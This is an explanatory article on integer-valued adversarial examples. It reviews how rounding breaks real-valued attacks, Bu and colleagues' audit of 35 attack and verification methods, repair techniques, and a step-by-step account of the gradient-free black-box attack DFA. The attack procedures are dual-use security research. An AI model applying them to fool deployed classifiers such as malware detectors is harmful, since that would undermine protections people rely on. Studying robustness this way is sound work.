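# Gradient-free search for integer-valued adversarial examples, and what it means for non-differentiable classifiers

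## Integer inputs, classifiers and search without gradients

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as a network that names the object in a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier assigns it a wrong class or one the attacker chose. Researchers have known since at least 2004 that small, deliberate changes can mislead classifiers, and in 2014 Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep neural networks. The changes can be too small to see. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made Inception-v3, a widely used image-recognition network, misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which moves a stored value by at most one step.

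Most methods for finding adversarial examples treat the input as a list of real numbers and follow the gradient, the slope of the model's output with respect to its input. But stored images and many columns in data tables hold whole numbers. Some classifiers also have no useful gradient, and some defences spoil the gradients of those that do. Gradient-free integer search tries whole-number changes directly and relies only on the classifier's outputs.

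### From stored integers to an answer

A greyscale image is a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255. A colour image has three such grids, called channels, for red, green and blue. Each number is a coordinate, and a step of one, such as from 120 to 121, is a level. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three channels, so an attacker can change 268,203 coordinates.

Many network designs handle such raw values badly, so engineers put a normaliser in front of the model to turn the integers into real numbers in a convenient range. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, accordingly write an image classifier as two steps,

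f(d) = g(T(d)),

where d is the integer image, T the normaliser and g the model that works on real numbers. Almost all the attacks they surveyed aim at g alone. What an outsider can reach is f.

The normaliser varies between software packages, even for the same network. Bu and colleagues give two versions of Inception-v3 as an example. The version supplied with the attack tool ZOO converts a stored value i to i/255 − 0.5, while the version in the software library Keras converts it to 2i/255 − 1. A stored value of 100 becomes −0.108 in the first and −0.216 in the second. If an attacker computes a value of −0.108 for the ZOO version but converts it back with the Keras formula, the result is 113.75 instead of 100, which is about fourteen levels too high and not an integer.

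Other models subtract the average pixel value of their training images, and some then divide by the standard deviation, so the mapping depends on data the attacker may never have seen. Bu and colleagues conclude that an attack that uses the target's own normaliser is not truly black-box, and they knew of no way to infer a hidden normaliser from outside. It is unclear how much this hinders attackers in practice, since a few formulas cover many public models and an attacker could try each one.

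A mismatch in preprocessing can make an attack less effective. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) attacks Magika, a system whose model reads only certain stretches of bytes from each file. When the defender shifted those stretches without telling the attacker, attacks prepared on the released model succeeded much less often on the altered one. Success rose to close to 100% once the attacker made changes larger than those used during training. Shifting the stretches hides some bytes from the model altogether, which is a more severe mismatch than a change of scale. An attacker who submits integers directly to f avoids the mismatch because the classifier applies T itself.

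The two-step picture gives two kinds of adversarial example: real-valued ones, which fool g, and integer ones, which fool f. Every value in an integer adversarial example is a legal integer, so the attacker can save it and submit it. A real-valued example must be rounded to become an integer one, and some fail to fool f after rounding. The rounding gap is the fraction that fail.

### Goals, access and distance

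An untargeted attack succeeds when the changed image d′ gets any class other than the original one, so f(d′) ≠ f(d). A targeted attack succeeds only when f(d′) = c, where c is a class the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on c, so their success rates are hard to interpret without knowing how the attacker chose c. Carlini and Wagner therefore run three versions of every test, with the easiest target for each image, the hardest, and a random one.

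The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and works through queries, submitting inputs and reading the answers. Grey-box attacks fall between, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Bu and colleagues call full access clearly impractical, but Carlini and Wagner consider it a realistic assumption, because an attacker with query access can train a substitute model, attack that, and transfer the results to the target. NIST instead justifies white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case, which holds whether or not real attackers have full access.

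With score feedback, the classifier returns a probability for every class, so an attacker who sees a wrong class rise from 2% to 5% can conclude that the change to the input helped. With label-only feedback, it returns only the winning class, so the attacker would get the same reply before and after that change. A service may also return the winning class with its probability, which is less information than full scores but much more than the label alone.

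An attacker free to change everything could simply submit a different picture, so attacks work under a limit on distance. Take a greyscale image of three pixels with the values (120, 200, 37) and change it to (123, 200, 33). The differences are +3, 0 and −4 levels, and the three common measures give:

- L0, the number of coordinates that changed: 2
- L2, the straight-line distance, √(3² + 0² + 4²): 5 levels
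- L-infinity, the largest change to any one coordinate: 4 levels

The perturbation budget, or epsilon, limits the L-infinity distance. With a budget of 4 levels, each pixel can take nine values, from four below the original to four above, or fewer if that range would extend past 0 or 255. Many papers measure distance with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which gives L2 and L-infinity distances of 0.020 and 0.016 in the example. The Keras normaliser would double both. Bu and colleagues measure the distance between the integer images instead, so the result doesn't depend on the normaliser.

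A limit on one distance measure is not equivalent to a limit on another. Changing every coordinate of an Inception-v3 input by ten levels gives an L-infinity distance of 10 and an L2 distance of about 5,180 levels, or 20 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attacker limited only by that L2 distance could instead change about 400 coordinates from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the measures captures exactly what a person would notice.

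### How a gradient attack works, and four ways it fails

For a gradient attack the attacker first picks a loss, a number that falls as the model's output approaches the wanted mistake. The gradient of the loss has one entry per coordinate, giving how fast the loss rises when that coordinate rises. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step,

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x)),

which moves every coordinate by the full budget ε in the direction that lowers the loss L. If the gradient at the three pixels above is (−0.02, 0.05, 0.001) and the budget is 4 levels, (120, 200, 37) becomes (124, 196, 33); only the signs of the slopes count. An iterative version takes smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the total change back to the budget. This works very well when nothing stands in the way. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, found that twenty such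 steps, each costing about one forward and one backward pass through the network, fooled Inception-v3 on practically every photograph it had classified correctly.

Four different things can stand in the way, and a cure for one need not cure the others.

A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient directly because that requires the network's weights. The gradient still exists, and if the classifier returns scores, the attacker can approximate it by slightly changing one input coordinate at a time and recording how the scores change. A single pass over an Inception-v3 input would take more than a quarter of a million queries. The attacker can also use the gradient of a substitute model.

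Neither remedy helps directly when the model is a step function. A decision tree classifies by a chain of threshold questions, such as whether the second pixel exceeds 150, and gives one fixed answer at the end of each chain. Its output is constant between thresholds, so the gradient there is zero. At a threshold the output jumps and has no gradient. An attacker with full access can compute the zero gradient but learns nothing from it, although full access still helps because the attacker can read the thresholds. Nudging a pixel fails too. Raising the second pixel from 200 to 201 doesn't change the answer, which stays the same unless the pixel drops by at least 50 levels. Combining hundreds of trees makes the steps smaller and more numerous, but the gradient between them is still zero. Bu and colleagues also describe their integer search problem as non-continuous, but they mean that the inputs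 are restricted to whole numbers. Their network still has a usable gradient.

Defences can distort a gradient that the attacker can still compute, an effect known as gradient masking. In defensive distillation, an early case, the defender trains one network with its final scores divided by a constant, which softens the probabilities, and then trains a second network on the first one's soft answers. The division is removed at test time, which leaves the second network's probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the usual loss is almost flat. The success rate of the attacks then available fell from 95% to 0.5%. But Carlini and Wagner used gradient attacks with a better-chosen loss and found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks. A better loss would not help against a decision tree, because its gradient is zero.

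Even with full access, a smooth model and no defence, a gradient step may land between two integers. If it raises a pixel from 120 to 120.3, an ordinary image file can't store the result, and rounding returns it to 120. NIST credits images with "the advantage of a continuous domain", which is true only of the numbers that reach g, because the file stores integers. Zhang and colleagues worked out that in an iterative attack on images of Inception-v3 size, if a step's total length is below about 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, rounding is likely to erase it entirely and waste the iteration. Spread evenly over all the coordinates, a step of that length moves each one by about a twentieth of a level.

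Remedies for rounding error exist, but they require the gradient, so an attacker who cannot obtain it cannot use them. Zhang and colleagues rounded after every step instead of once at the end, so that later steps could compensate, and the average L2 distortion of their attack after twenty steps fell from 1.44 to 0.41. The method in *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide which way to round each fractional pixel.

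Rounding can also help the defender. In *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026), the inputs take only the values 0 and 1, and rounding them before classification undoes every change smaller than 0.5. Accuracy under the fast gradient sign method stayed exactly at its attack-free level for budgets up to 0.3. Rounding does not protect against an attacker who flips a 0 to a 1, because the result is still a valid integer input.

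### Sampling, scoring and resampling

Derivative-free optimisation means minimising a function using only its values at chosen points. In an attack, the points are perturbations within the budget, and the function is a score that falls as the classifier gets closer to the mistake the attacker wants. The probability of the correct class is one such score. The attacker draws several perturbations at random, adds each to the image, queries the classifier and ranks the results, then samples more heavily near the better ones. The attacker repeats this until a perturbation succeeds or the queries run out.

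If an attacker can change each of three pixels by up to 4 levels in either direction, there are 9³ = 729 possible perturbations, few enough to try them all. On an Inception-v3 input with a budget of 10 levels, each coordinate has up to 21 possible changes and the number of combinations has more than 350,000 digits, so the attack depends almost entirely on how well a few samples guide the next draw. Suppose, in the three-pixel case, that the correct class scores 0.62 after the change (+3, 0, −4), 0.65 after (−1, +2, −3), and above 0.9 after three draws that raise the third pixel. Without computing a gradient, the attacker has some reason to draw later changes to the third pixel from between −4 and 0.

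DFA, Bu and colleagues' attack, narrows integer ranges in roughly this way. They recommend the approach for functions that are non-differentiable or can only be tested, and on that basis claim that it can attack non-differentiable classifiers. Their experiments used neural networks, so the claim is inferred from the method's design for classifiers such as tree ensembles.

The inference is reasonable but has a weak point. A step function is not a problem in itself, because the search doesn't use gradients, but the search does need samples with different scores. If all the samples in a draw land on the same step, they get the same score, and ranking them is guesswork. Label-only feedback causes the same problem for any classifier if the attacker scores samples by the label alone, because they all get the same score until one of them changes the label.

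Narrowing a range also assumes that the numbers have a meaningful order. Pixel values do, because they measure brightness. If lowering a pixel by 2 levels helps and lowering it by 4 helps, lowering it by 3 is worth trying, although the classifier may not respond evenly across that range. Word tokens, the numbered vocabulary entries through which language models read text, have no such order. Token 4,001 may stand for part of a verb and token 4,002 for a place name, so the entries numbered between two useful tokens may have nothing in common with either. A data table may store both kinds of value as integers, such as age in years, which is ordered, and an occupation code, which usually is not.

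## What rounding does to adversarial images found in real numbers

Some real-valued adversarial examples stop working once the attacker rounds them to integers. Carlini and Wagner called this the discretisation problem and wrote that rounding each value to the nearest integer would "slightly degrade the quality of the adversarial example". When a rounded image no longer fooled the classifier, they repaired it with a greedy search, which changed one pixel value at a time to another integer until the classifier made the intended mistake again. The search never failed in their tests, and they counted an attack as a success only after rounding and repair.

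Earlier attacks gave little reason to worry about rounding. If an attack moves each pixel by a tenth of the full range, about 25 levels, a rounding error of half a level rarely changes the outcome. Carlini and Wagner's attack found much smaller changes, and rounding can erase a larger share of them.

Petrov and Hospedales (2019) similarly warned in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that comparing attacks by the smallest change each one needs is of little value in some cases, because rounding can make the attacked classifier right again. They also noted that many papers already measure on rounded images, though some don't mention it. Bu and colleagues instead claim that almost all published success rates ignore the conversion to integers and are inflated. Their audit doesn't quite settle the disagreement, because it classifies how each method searches and treats rounding,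 not whether its published success rates were measured before or after rounding.

### Thirty-five methods on paper

In the first part of the audit, Bu and colleagues analyzed published methods, mostly from the papers and partly from source code. They covered 25 attacks (15 white-box and 10 black-box) and 10 verification methods, which try to prove that no adversarial example exists within a budget. For each method, they asked whether it searches over integers or real numbers, whether it deals with the conversion, and, if not, whether a user could avoid the problem by changing a setting.

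They concluded that the problem affects 29 of the 35 methods, which search over real numbers and ignore rounding. The journal version also gives 29, except in one passage that gives 28 because it counts the verifier DSGMK as searching over integers.

Of the 29, 23 have no setting that would avoid the problem. Eight of these are attacks that take their perturbation straight from an optimiser, seven are attacks that use random noise or varying step lengths, and eight are verifiers. Two other attacks, MBIM and JSMA, let the user set the step size to a whole number of levels. The last four build on other attacks and inherit whatever problem those have.

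### Twenty tools in practice

For the second part, Bu and colleagues ran the 20 tools whose code was public. Let N be the number of test images, N_v the number for which the tool found a real-valued adversarial example, and N_i the number that still worked after conversion to integers. Then

- success rate = N_v / N
- true success rate = N_i / N
- rounding gap = (N_v − N_i) / N_v

ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries, succeeded on 58 of 100 images, and 6 of those 58 remained adversarial after conversion. Its success rate is 58% and its true success rate is 6%. Its gap, the share of its successes lost in conversion, is 52/58, or 89.7%. A tool that rarely succeeds can therefore still have a large gap.

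Fourteen of the 20 tools had a gap. Eight lost more than half of their successes, and six of those lost more than 70%. The table lists nine of the tools, all run on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

| Tool | How it searches | Success rate | True success rate | Rounding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Follows the gradient in whole-level steps | 100% | 100% | 0% |
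| GenAttack | Breeds perturbations with a genetic algorithm | 100% | 91% | 9% |
| L-BFGS | Runs a general-purpose optimiser on gradients | 100% | 77% | 23% |
| NES-PGD | Estimates the gradient from queries | 100% | 53% | 47% |
| Boundary attack (DBA) | Walks from another image towards the original | 100% | 28% | 72% |
| DeepFool | Computes a short step across the boundary | 100% | 23% | 77% |
| Bandits | Estimates the gradient from queries | 94% | 11% | 88.3% |
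| ZOO | Estimates the gradient from queries | 58% | 6% | 89.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | Minimises the L2 distance | 100% | 10% | 90% |

The fourteen include some trivial cases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) had a gap of 0.03%, or three images out of 10,000, and two verifiers had gaps below 3%.

The analysis on paper agreed with the measurements for 16 of the 20 tools. MBIM and JSMA were on the list of 29 but had no gap at their default settings. FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack were not on the list, because their inventors had considered rounding, but both had a gap. The Carlini-Wagner attack had one because the default version of the tool doesn't include the greedy search. Carlini gave Bu and colleagues a version with the search, but it handled only MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The 10% therefore describes the tool as a user would normally run it on photographs.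 It doesn't contradict the success rates that Carlini and Wagner published, which include the search.

### Why some attacks lose and others do not

BIM has no gap because it starts from a stored image and adds or subtracts whole levels, so its pixel values are always integers. FGSM's default budget was 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 76.5 levels, so a changed pixel could end halfway between two integers. When Bu and colleagues set the budget to 76/255 instead, the gap disappeared, and the true success rate was 98.55%, compared with 98.58% before.

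Many other attacks look for the smallest change that works. They end just past the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer switches from one class to another, so a small error can carry the image back across it. The clearest test of this explanation used Foolbox, a software toolkit with its own versions of BIM and MBIM. By default, Foolbox adds a binary search along the line between the original image and the adversarial one to find the point where the classifier's answer changes. The search shortens the perturbation, which improves the attack by the usual distance measures. But with the search on and the other settings unchanged, Bu and colleagues saw the gap rise from 0 to 90% for both attacks, meaning that nine out of ten adversarial images no longer worked once saved.

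The longer the boundary attack ran, the fewer of its images stayed adversarial after rounding. The attack starts from an image of the target class and moves towards the original while staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The share of images that stayed adversarial fell from 51% after 1,000 iterations to 28% after 5,000, when the images were much closer to the originals.

A short calculation gives the size of the rounding error for an Inception-v3 input, with its 268,203 coordinates. Suppose the fractional parts of the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Rounding to the nearest integer then makes an error between −0.5 and 0.5 levels at each coordinate, and the square of that error averages 1/12. The image moves by an L2 distance of

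√(268,203 / 12) ≈ 150 levels,

or 0.59 on the 0-to-1 scale. Rounding down makes an error between 0 and 1 level, whose square averages 1/3, and the distance is

√(268,203 / 3) = 299 levels,

or 1.17. Rounding down moves the image twice as far, but it need not do twice the damage. Most of the distance comes from darkening the whole image evenly by half a level, which alone amounts to 259 levels.

The default Carlini-Wagner perturbations were about as small as these errors. Bu and colleagues report a mean squared error (the average squared change per coordinate) of 0.00000151, which on the 0-to-1 scale corresponds to an L2 distance of 0.64 and a typical change of 0.31 levels per coordinate. The assumption of evenly spread fractions doesn't hold for changes this small. Rounding to the nearest integer erases any change of less than half a level, and with a mean squared error this low, at least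 60% of the coordinates must have changed by less than that.

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) describe the same effect in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*. Some networks, such as ResNet-18, are so easy to fool that an attack needs only a very weak change, which rounding partly destroys. A large rounding gap can therefore be a sign of a fragile network that a slightly stronger attack would still fool.

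Larger perturbations are not always more likely to remain adversarial after rounding. Bandits typically changed a coordinate by nearly 12 levels, about 37 times as much as the Carlini-Wagner attack, yet 88% of its successes failed after rounding. One reason may be that the attack stops at its first success, with almost no margin. Even then, if rounding errors had no preferred direction relative to the boundary, about half of the images lying right on it should remain adversarial. A loss of 88% suggests a more systematic effect, perhaps the uniform darkening that rounding down produces. DeepFool's failures are also hard to explain by margin alone. Bu and colleagues raised its overshoot, the factor by which it lengthens its step to get clear of the boundary, from 1.02 to 2, and the true success rate rose only from 23% to 24%.

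### How far the figures can be trusted

The ImageNet tests used 100 photographs, one from each of 100 randomly chosen classes, and four standard networks classified all of them correctly. With a sample of that size, a measured true success rate of 10% is compatible with an underlying rate of roughly 5% to 18%. The large gaps in success rate are far beyond what chance would produce. For GenAttack's 91%, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 96%.

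The audit's results cannot be used to rank the tools. Bu and colleagues kept each tool close to its original set-up, so the tools attacked different networks, some on photographs and some on digits. They ran mostly targeted attacks, but used untargeted attacks for the tools designed for them. They warn that comparisons between tools may be unfair.

They also left the settings at their defaults, so the results reflect what a user gets by running a tool and saving the output. Bu and colleagues cite questions from users whose adversarial images had stopped working after being saved, posted on the public issue pages of three widely used attack tools, DeepXplore, Foolbox and CleverHans. An attacker who knows about rounding can get much better results than the defaults give.

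Bu and colleagues converted the images with each tool's own converter, which undoes the target's normaliser. A black-box attacker who had to guess the normaliser could lose more images, so in that respect the audit understates the difficulty.

The direction of rounding matters more for the size of the gap, but it is not clear which tools rounded which way. Bu and colleagues state that the default is to round each value down. If so, some images failed because of a poor choice of converter, and rounding to the nearest integer might have kept them adversarial. But in their tuning experiments, they report a maximum conversion error of about 0.5 for almost every tool. That fits rounding to the nearest integer, since rounding down can be off by almost a full level.

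Whether an attacker has to round also depends on the file format. According to *DMS*, the formats that AI researchers use most, JPEG, PNG and BMP, store integers, while TIFF, RAW and OpenEXR can hold fractional values. An attacker whose target accepts files that hold fractional values could in principle skip the rounding. JPEG compression also discards information, so saving to JPEG risks losses beyond those in the audit, which measured only the conversion to integers.

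### What rounding does to verifiers

A verifier tries to prove that no perturbation within a given budget changes the classifier's answer. If it finds no proof, it may return a counterexample, an input within the budget that the classifier gets wrong. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with either a valid proof or a genuine counterexample. Bu and colleagues name BILVNC, MIPVerify, Planet and ReluVal as methods claimed to be complete. They argue that these methods are complete for g, the network that works on real numbers, but not for f, the classifier that takes integer images.

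A proof that g has no adversarial examples within the budget also holds for f, provided the verifier assumes the right normaliser, because every integer image within the budget corresponds to a point in the region of real numbers that the verifier examined. A counterexample for g, however, may not be one for f. If a network makes a mistake only when one pixel lies between 120.2 and 120.7, a verifier that works on real numbers can return 120.4 as a counterexample, although the classifier is right at both 120 and 121. The verifier has then reported a weakness that no ordinary image file can exploit, and it cannot certify a classifier that is robust on integers.

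In the audit, MIPVerify found counterexamples for 42% of 100 MNIST images, and none were still adversarial after conversion to integers. This is expected from a verifier that returns the nearest counterexample, because that counterexample lies on the decision boundary. For Planet, 46% of the counterexamples were still adversarial. The listed sample for Planet is 20 images, and 46% of 20 is not a whole number, so the count behind that figure is unclear.

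These failures don't show that the classifiers were safe. The audit converted only the counterexamples that the verifiers returned, and another integer image within the same budget might still have fooled the network. Checking this would require a verifier that searches the integer images directly.

Bu and colleagues obtained the figure for DeepPoly, a third verifier, differently. They compared its results at budgets of 0.3 and 76/255, and the rate fell from 45% to 44%. No integer image can use the extra half level in the larger budget, so anyone verifying an image classifier would do better to state the budget in whole levels.

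Some verifiers avoid the rounding problem. DLV examines a discrete set of inputs, and SafeCV moves each pixel only to its lowest or highest value. Neither showed a gap between results before and after rounding, in tests on 20 MNIST images for DLV and 100 for SafeCV, though neither is claimed to be complete.

### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair, changing a setting, fully removed the gap for only one of the 14 tools, FGSM. For three others (the Carlini-Wagner attack, NES-PGD and the boundary attack), it raised the true success rate, with some drawbacks. Bu and colleagues found no setting that helped the remaining ten.

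Fixed steps of one level suit attacks that follow a known gradient, but they can slow a black-box attack badly. When Bu and colleagues fixed the step of NES-PGD at one level and its budget at ten, the true success rate rose from 53% to 73%, but the average number of queries per image rose from 12,500 to about 215,000. For the boundary attack, fixed steps raised the true success rate after 1,000 iterations from 51% to 62%, while the mean squared error grew 45-fold. Cutting GenAttack's budget from 12.75 levels to 10 lowered its true success rate from 91% to 56%, and switching off its adaptive steps as well lowered it to 46%.

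The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting that makes it continue until the wrong class wins by a chosen margin. At a higher setting, its true success rate rose from 10% to 99%. The mean squared error was about four times that at the default, so the L2 distance roughly doubled, but the typical change was still only 0.6 levels per coordinate. The audit's most quoted result, the fall from 100% to 10%, therefore depends heavily on the default margin of zero. ZOO has the same setting, but it had no successes at the two higher values because it could no longer find images with the required margin.

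Greedy search repairs rounded images without moving them much further from the original. On MNIST it raised the true success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack from 22.9% to 99.7%, while the mean squared error increased by less than 1%. With better-chosen constants, it raised the rate from 60% to 100%. The search took 237 steps with those constants, but with the defaults it apparently ran to a limit of 200,000 steps. It needs frequent access to the network's gradients because each step changes the pixel with the largest gradient.

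Gradient-guided rounding is quicker because it treats all the pixels at once. It rounds a fractional value up if a higher value helps the attack, and down if a lower value does. Bu and colleagues tried it on four white-box attacks:

- Carlini-Wagner: true success rate up from 10% to 82%
- L-BFGS: from 77% to 97%
- DeepFool: from 23% to 36%
- DeepXplore: from 28% to 37%

The mean squared error was 1.9 times as large on average over the four. The method rounds every fractional pixel in the direction that helps the attack, including many that could have returned to their original value without weakening it.

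Bonnet and colleagues choose more selectively, by treating the conversion as an optimisation problem. Let p_i be the real-valued change at coordinate i, and ℓ_i the integer change that replaces it. They allow ℓ_i to be one of d neighbouring integers around p_i. With d = 2, a change of 0.3 levels may become 0 or 1. An image with n coordinates then has d^n possible versions, far too many to test. Among those that still fool the classifier, the method looks for the one with the lowest cost D(ℓ), by minimising

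D(ℓ) + λL(ℓ).

Here L is the log-probability of the true class minus the log-probability of the wrong class, so the attack works when L is negative. λ sets the weight of the attack's success relative to the cost.

The method replaces L with a linear approximation based on its gradient, which separates the sum into one small problem for each coordinate. If the penalty is the squared size of the change, the ideal change at coordinate i is λ|g_i|/2 in the direction that lowers L, where g_i is the gradient at that coordinate. The method picks the allowed integer closest to this ideal. In the example of 0.3 levels, if raising the pixel lowers L, the change becomes 1 where λ|g_i|/2 is above one half and 0 where it is below. At λ = 0, every pixel goes as close to its original value as the allowed range permits. As λ grows, the pixels with the steepest gradients switch first. The method uses binary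 search to find the smallest λ that works, and it checks each attempt on the real network because the linear approximation is crude.

An earlier version of this method kept the ordinary L2 distance low. Bonnet and colleagues instead want to hide the changes from software that detects hidden data in images, so they penalize changes less in textured areas, where such software has more trouble finding them.

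*DMS* adds a second stage to gradient-guided rounding. The gradient at a single point is accurate only for tiny changes, so it can be misleading when a pixel changes by a whole level. The second stage adds up gradients along a path between two versions of the image and uses the total to choose which pixels to raise or lower by one level. In tests with fourteen attacks, ten networks and two datasets, *DMS* reports better results than rounding to the nearest integer, rounding down or rounding up. It presents gradient-guided rounding as new, although Bonnet and colleagues and Bu and colleagues had both used it earlier.

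Greedy search and all three gradient-based ways of rounding are hard to use in a black-box attack, because estimating a gradient takes so many queries. Bu and colleagues put the number at 500,000 for one Inception-v3 input, so they tested gradient-guided rounding only on white-box attacks. An attacker could take the gradient from a substitute model, but the rounding choices would then have to work on the target too. An attack that searches only among integers, as DFA does, needs no rounding.

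## An attack that searches integer perturbations directly

DFA (Derivative-Free Attack) restricts its perturbations to whole pixel levels from the start. It adds a perturbation to a stored image, submits the result and reads the returned probabilities. Bu and colleagues designed it because their audit had found no effective and efficient black-box attack of this kind. When rounding ruins an adversarial image, a white-box attacker can quickly make another, but a black-box attacker needs more queries to replace it.

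The attacker must know the input format, such as a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, and receive the probability of every class. The attacker doesn't need to know the network, its training data or its normaliser.

### The search space and the score

A perturbation δ assigns an integer δ[p] to every coordinate p. With a budget of ε levels, the search space contains every perturbation for which

−ε ≤ δ[p] ≤ ε

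at each coordinate, so a budget of 10 allows 21 values. DFA stores this space as two numbers per coordinate, the lowest and the highest change it currently allows.

Adding δ to the image d can push a pixel below 0 or above 255, so DFA clips the sum:

(d ⊕ δ)[p] = min(255, max(0, d[p] + δ[p])).

A pixel at 250 with a change of +8 is clipped to 255, an effective change of +5. Clipping keeps every image the attacker submits legal, but it also means that different perturbations can give the same image. The background of an MNIST digit is black, stored as 0, so with a budget of 64 levels, 65 of the 129 possible changes to a background pixel leave it at 0.

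Bu and colleagues score each perturbation by a "dissatisfaction degree" D, which the attack tries to bring down to zero. For an untargeted attack,

- D(δ) = 0 if the classifier gives d ⊕ δ a class other than the original one
- D(δ) = 1 − p₂ otherwise, where p₂ is the second-largest probability.

For a targeted attack with target class c,

- D(δ) = 0 if the classifier gives d ⊕ δ the class c
- D(δ) = 1 − p_c otherwise, where p_c is the probability of c.

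If the classifier assigns a probability of 0.70 to "flamingo" and 0.20 to the runner-up, the untargeted score is 0.80. Until the attack succeeds, the class the attacker is trying to raise cannot have a probability above 0.5, because some other class is at least as probable. The score therefore stays at 0.5 or above until the attack succeeds, when it drops to 0.

The untargeted score lets the runner-up differ from one sample to the next, so the wrong class doesn't have to be fixed early. But the score doesn't include the original class's probability. Suppose a perturbation raises the runner-up from 0.20 to 0.25 and the original class from 0.50 to 0.70. The score improves from 0.80 to 0.75, even though the original class's lead has grown from 0.30 to 0.45. A score based on the difference between the two probabilities would avoid this.

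Bu and colleagues chose the L-infinity limit because it spreads the change evenly. Limits on L0 or L2 usually give a smaller overall change but allow large changes at single coordinates, which a person may notice. The researchers expect that DFA could be adapted to those limits by modifying its score, but they leave this to future work.

### How RACOS narrows a search

DFA is built on RACOS (randomized coordinate shrinking), which Yu, Qian and Hu (2016) developed in *Derivative-Free Optimization via Classification* for functions that a user can evaluate but perhaps not differentiate. RACOS sorts samples into good and bad, then looks for a box, with one range per coordinate, that contains a good sample and no bad ones. It does not fit a statistical model to the function, as some derivative-free optimisers do.

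With Yu and colleagues' settings, a round on a continuous problem goes as follows:

1. Evaluate 100 samples. Label the best one good and the other 99 bad.
2. Start with a box that covers the whole space. Pick a random coordinate and a random bad sample, and cut the range at a random point between the good value and the bad one, keeping the side with the good value. Repeat until every bad sample lies outside the box.
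3. Fix all coordinates except one, chosen at random, at the good sample's values.
4. Draw a new sample from what remains of the box. In 5% of cases, draw it from the whole space instead.

RACOS repeats steps 2 to 4, using a new box for each sample, until it has another 100 samples. It keeps a separate record of the best sample so far.

For variables with only two values, step 2 of RACOS fixes the chosen coordinate at the good sample's value instead of cutting a range. Yu and colleagues note that this extends directly to larger sets of values. The rule doesn't need the values to have an order, so it would also suit an occupation code. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) applies RACOS to tables with both numerical and categorical columns, searching bounded intervals for the numbers and finite lists for the categories. The aim is to find changes to a record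 that would alter the prediction of a language model that reads example records in its prompt. DFA only cuts ranges, so an attacker using it on a table with category codes would have to bring back the value-fixing rule for those columns.

Bu and colleagues cite RACOS's advantage over genetic algorithms and other optimisers as a reason for choosing this type of method, but the comparisons behind that claim used much smaller problems. Yu and colleagues tested RACOS on two standard mathematical functions with 10 to 1,000 variables, on splitting datasets of 208 to 1,000 items into two groups, and on training classifiers with 123 or 256 features. In most tests, they allowed 30 or 40 evaluations per variable. An attack on an Inception-v3 input has 268,203 variables, so 30 evaluations per variable would take about eight million queries. The attacker has an easier goal, though, because any perturbation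 that fools the classifier will do, whereas Yu and colleagues measured how close each optimiser came to the minimum.

### DFA's loop

DFA has three main settings: the number of new samples per iteration, s; the number of samples it counts as good, k; and the number of coordinates it changes in each new sample, u. It runs as follows:

1. Draw s + k perturbations at random from the full search space, submit the resulting images and score them.
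2. If any perturbation scores 0, stop and return it.
3. Call the k best perturbations good and the other s bad.
4. Copy a randomly chosen good perturbation and pick u coordinates at random.
5. At each of these coordinates, count how many bad perturbations have a value above the good one and how many have a value below it. If more lie above, lower the upper end of the range to a random integer between the good value and the nearest bad value above it. Otherwise, raise the lower end to a random integer between the nearest bad value below and the good value.
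6. Replace the copy's value at each of the u coordinates with a random integer from the narrowed range, then restore all ranges to their full width.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until there are s new perturbations. Submit and score them, keep the best s + k of the old and new ones together, and return to step 2.

Suppose one coordinate has a budget of 10, and its value is 2 in the good perturbation and 6, 8 and −4 in the three bad ones. Two of the three bad values are above 2, so DFA lowers the upper end of the range to a random integer from 2 to 6. If it draws 4, it picks the new value from the 15 integers from −10 to 4. Twelve of these are below 2, so the new value has an 80% chance of being lower than the old one. Without the narrowing, the chance would be 12 in 21, or 57%.

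Suppose the draw gives −7. If the stored pixel is 120, the copy has 113 there instead of 122. DFA changes the other chosen coordinates in the same way and then submits the image once. Because the score applies to all the changes together, DFA can keep a harmful change that was made alongside a helpful one.

The narrowed range still contains −4, the value of the third bad perturbation. It would also have contained 6 if DFA had drawn 6 as the upper end. RACOS would have kept narrowing the box until it excluded every bad sample. DFA instead follows the majority at each coordinate and does not check that the new perturbation lies away from the bad ones.

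DFA also stops sampling from the whole space after the first step, whereas RACOS does so 5% of the time. RACOS replaces its samples in each round, but DFA lets old samples compete with new ones, so the best perturbation always stays in the pool and the best score never gets worse. *Derivative-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a review, describes a later version of RACOS called SRACOS that similarly reuses earlier solutions to build its batches.

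Bu and colleagues describe DFA as refining a large search space into small sub-spaces. Each refinement lasts for only one new sample, because step 6 restores the ranges to avoid overfitting. Only the pool of s + k perturbations carries over from one iteration to the next.

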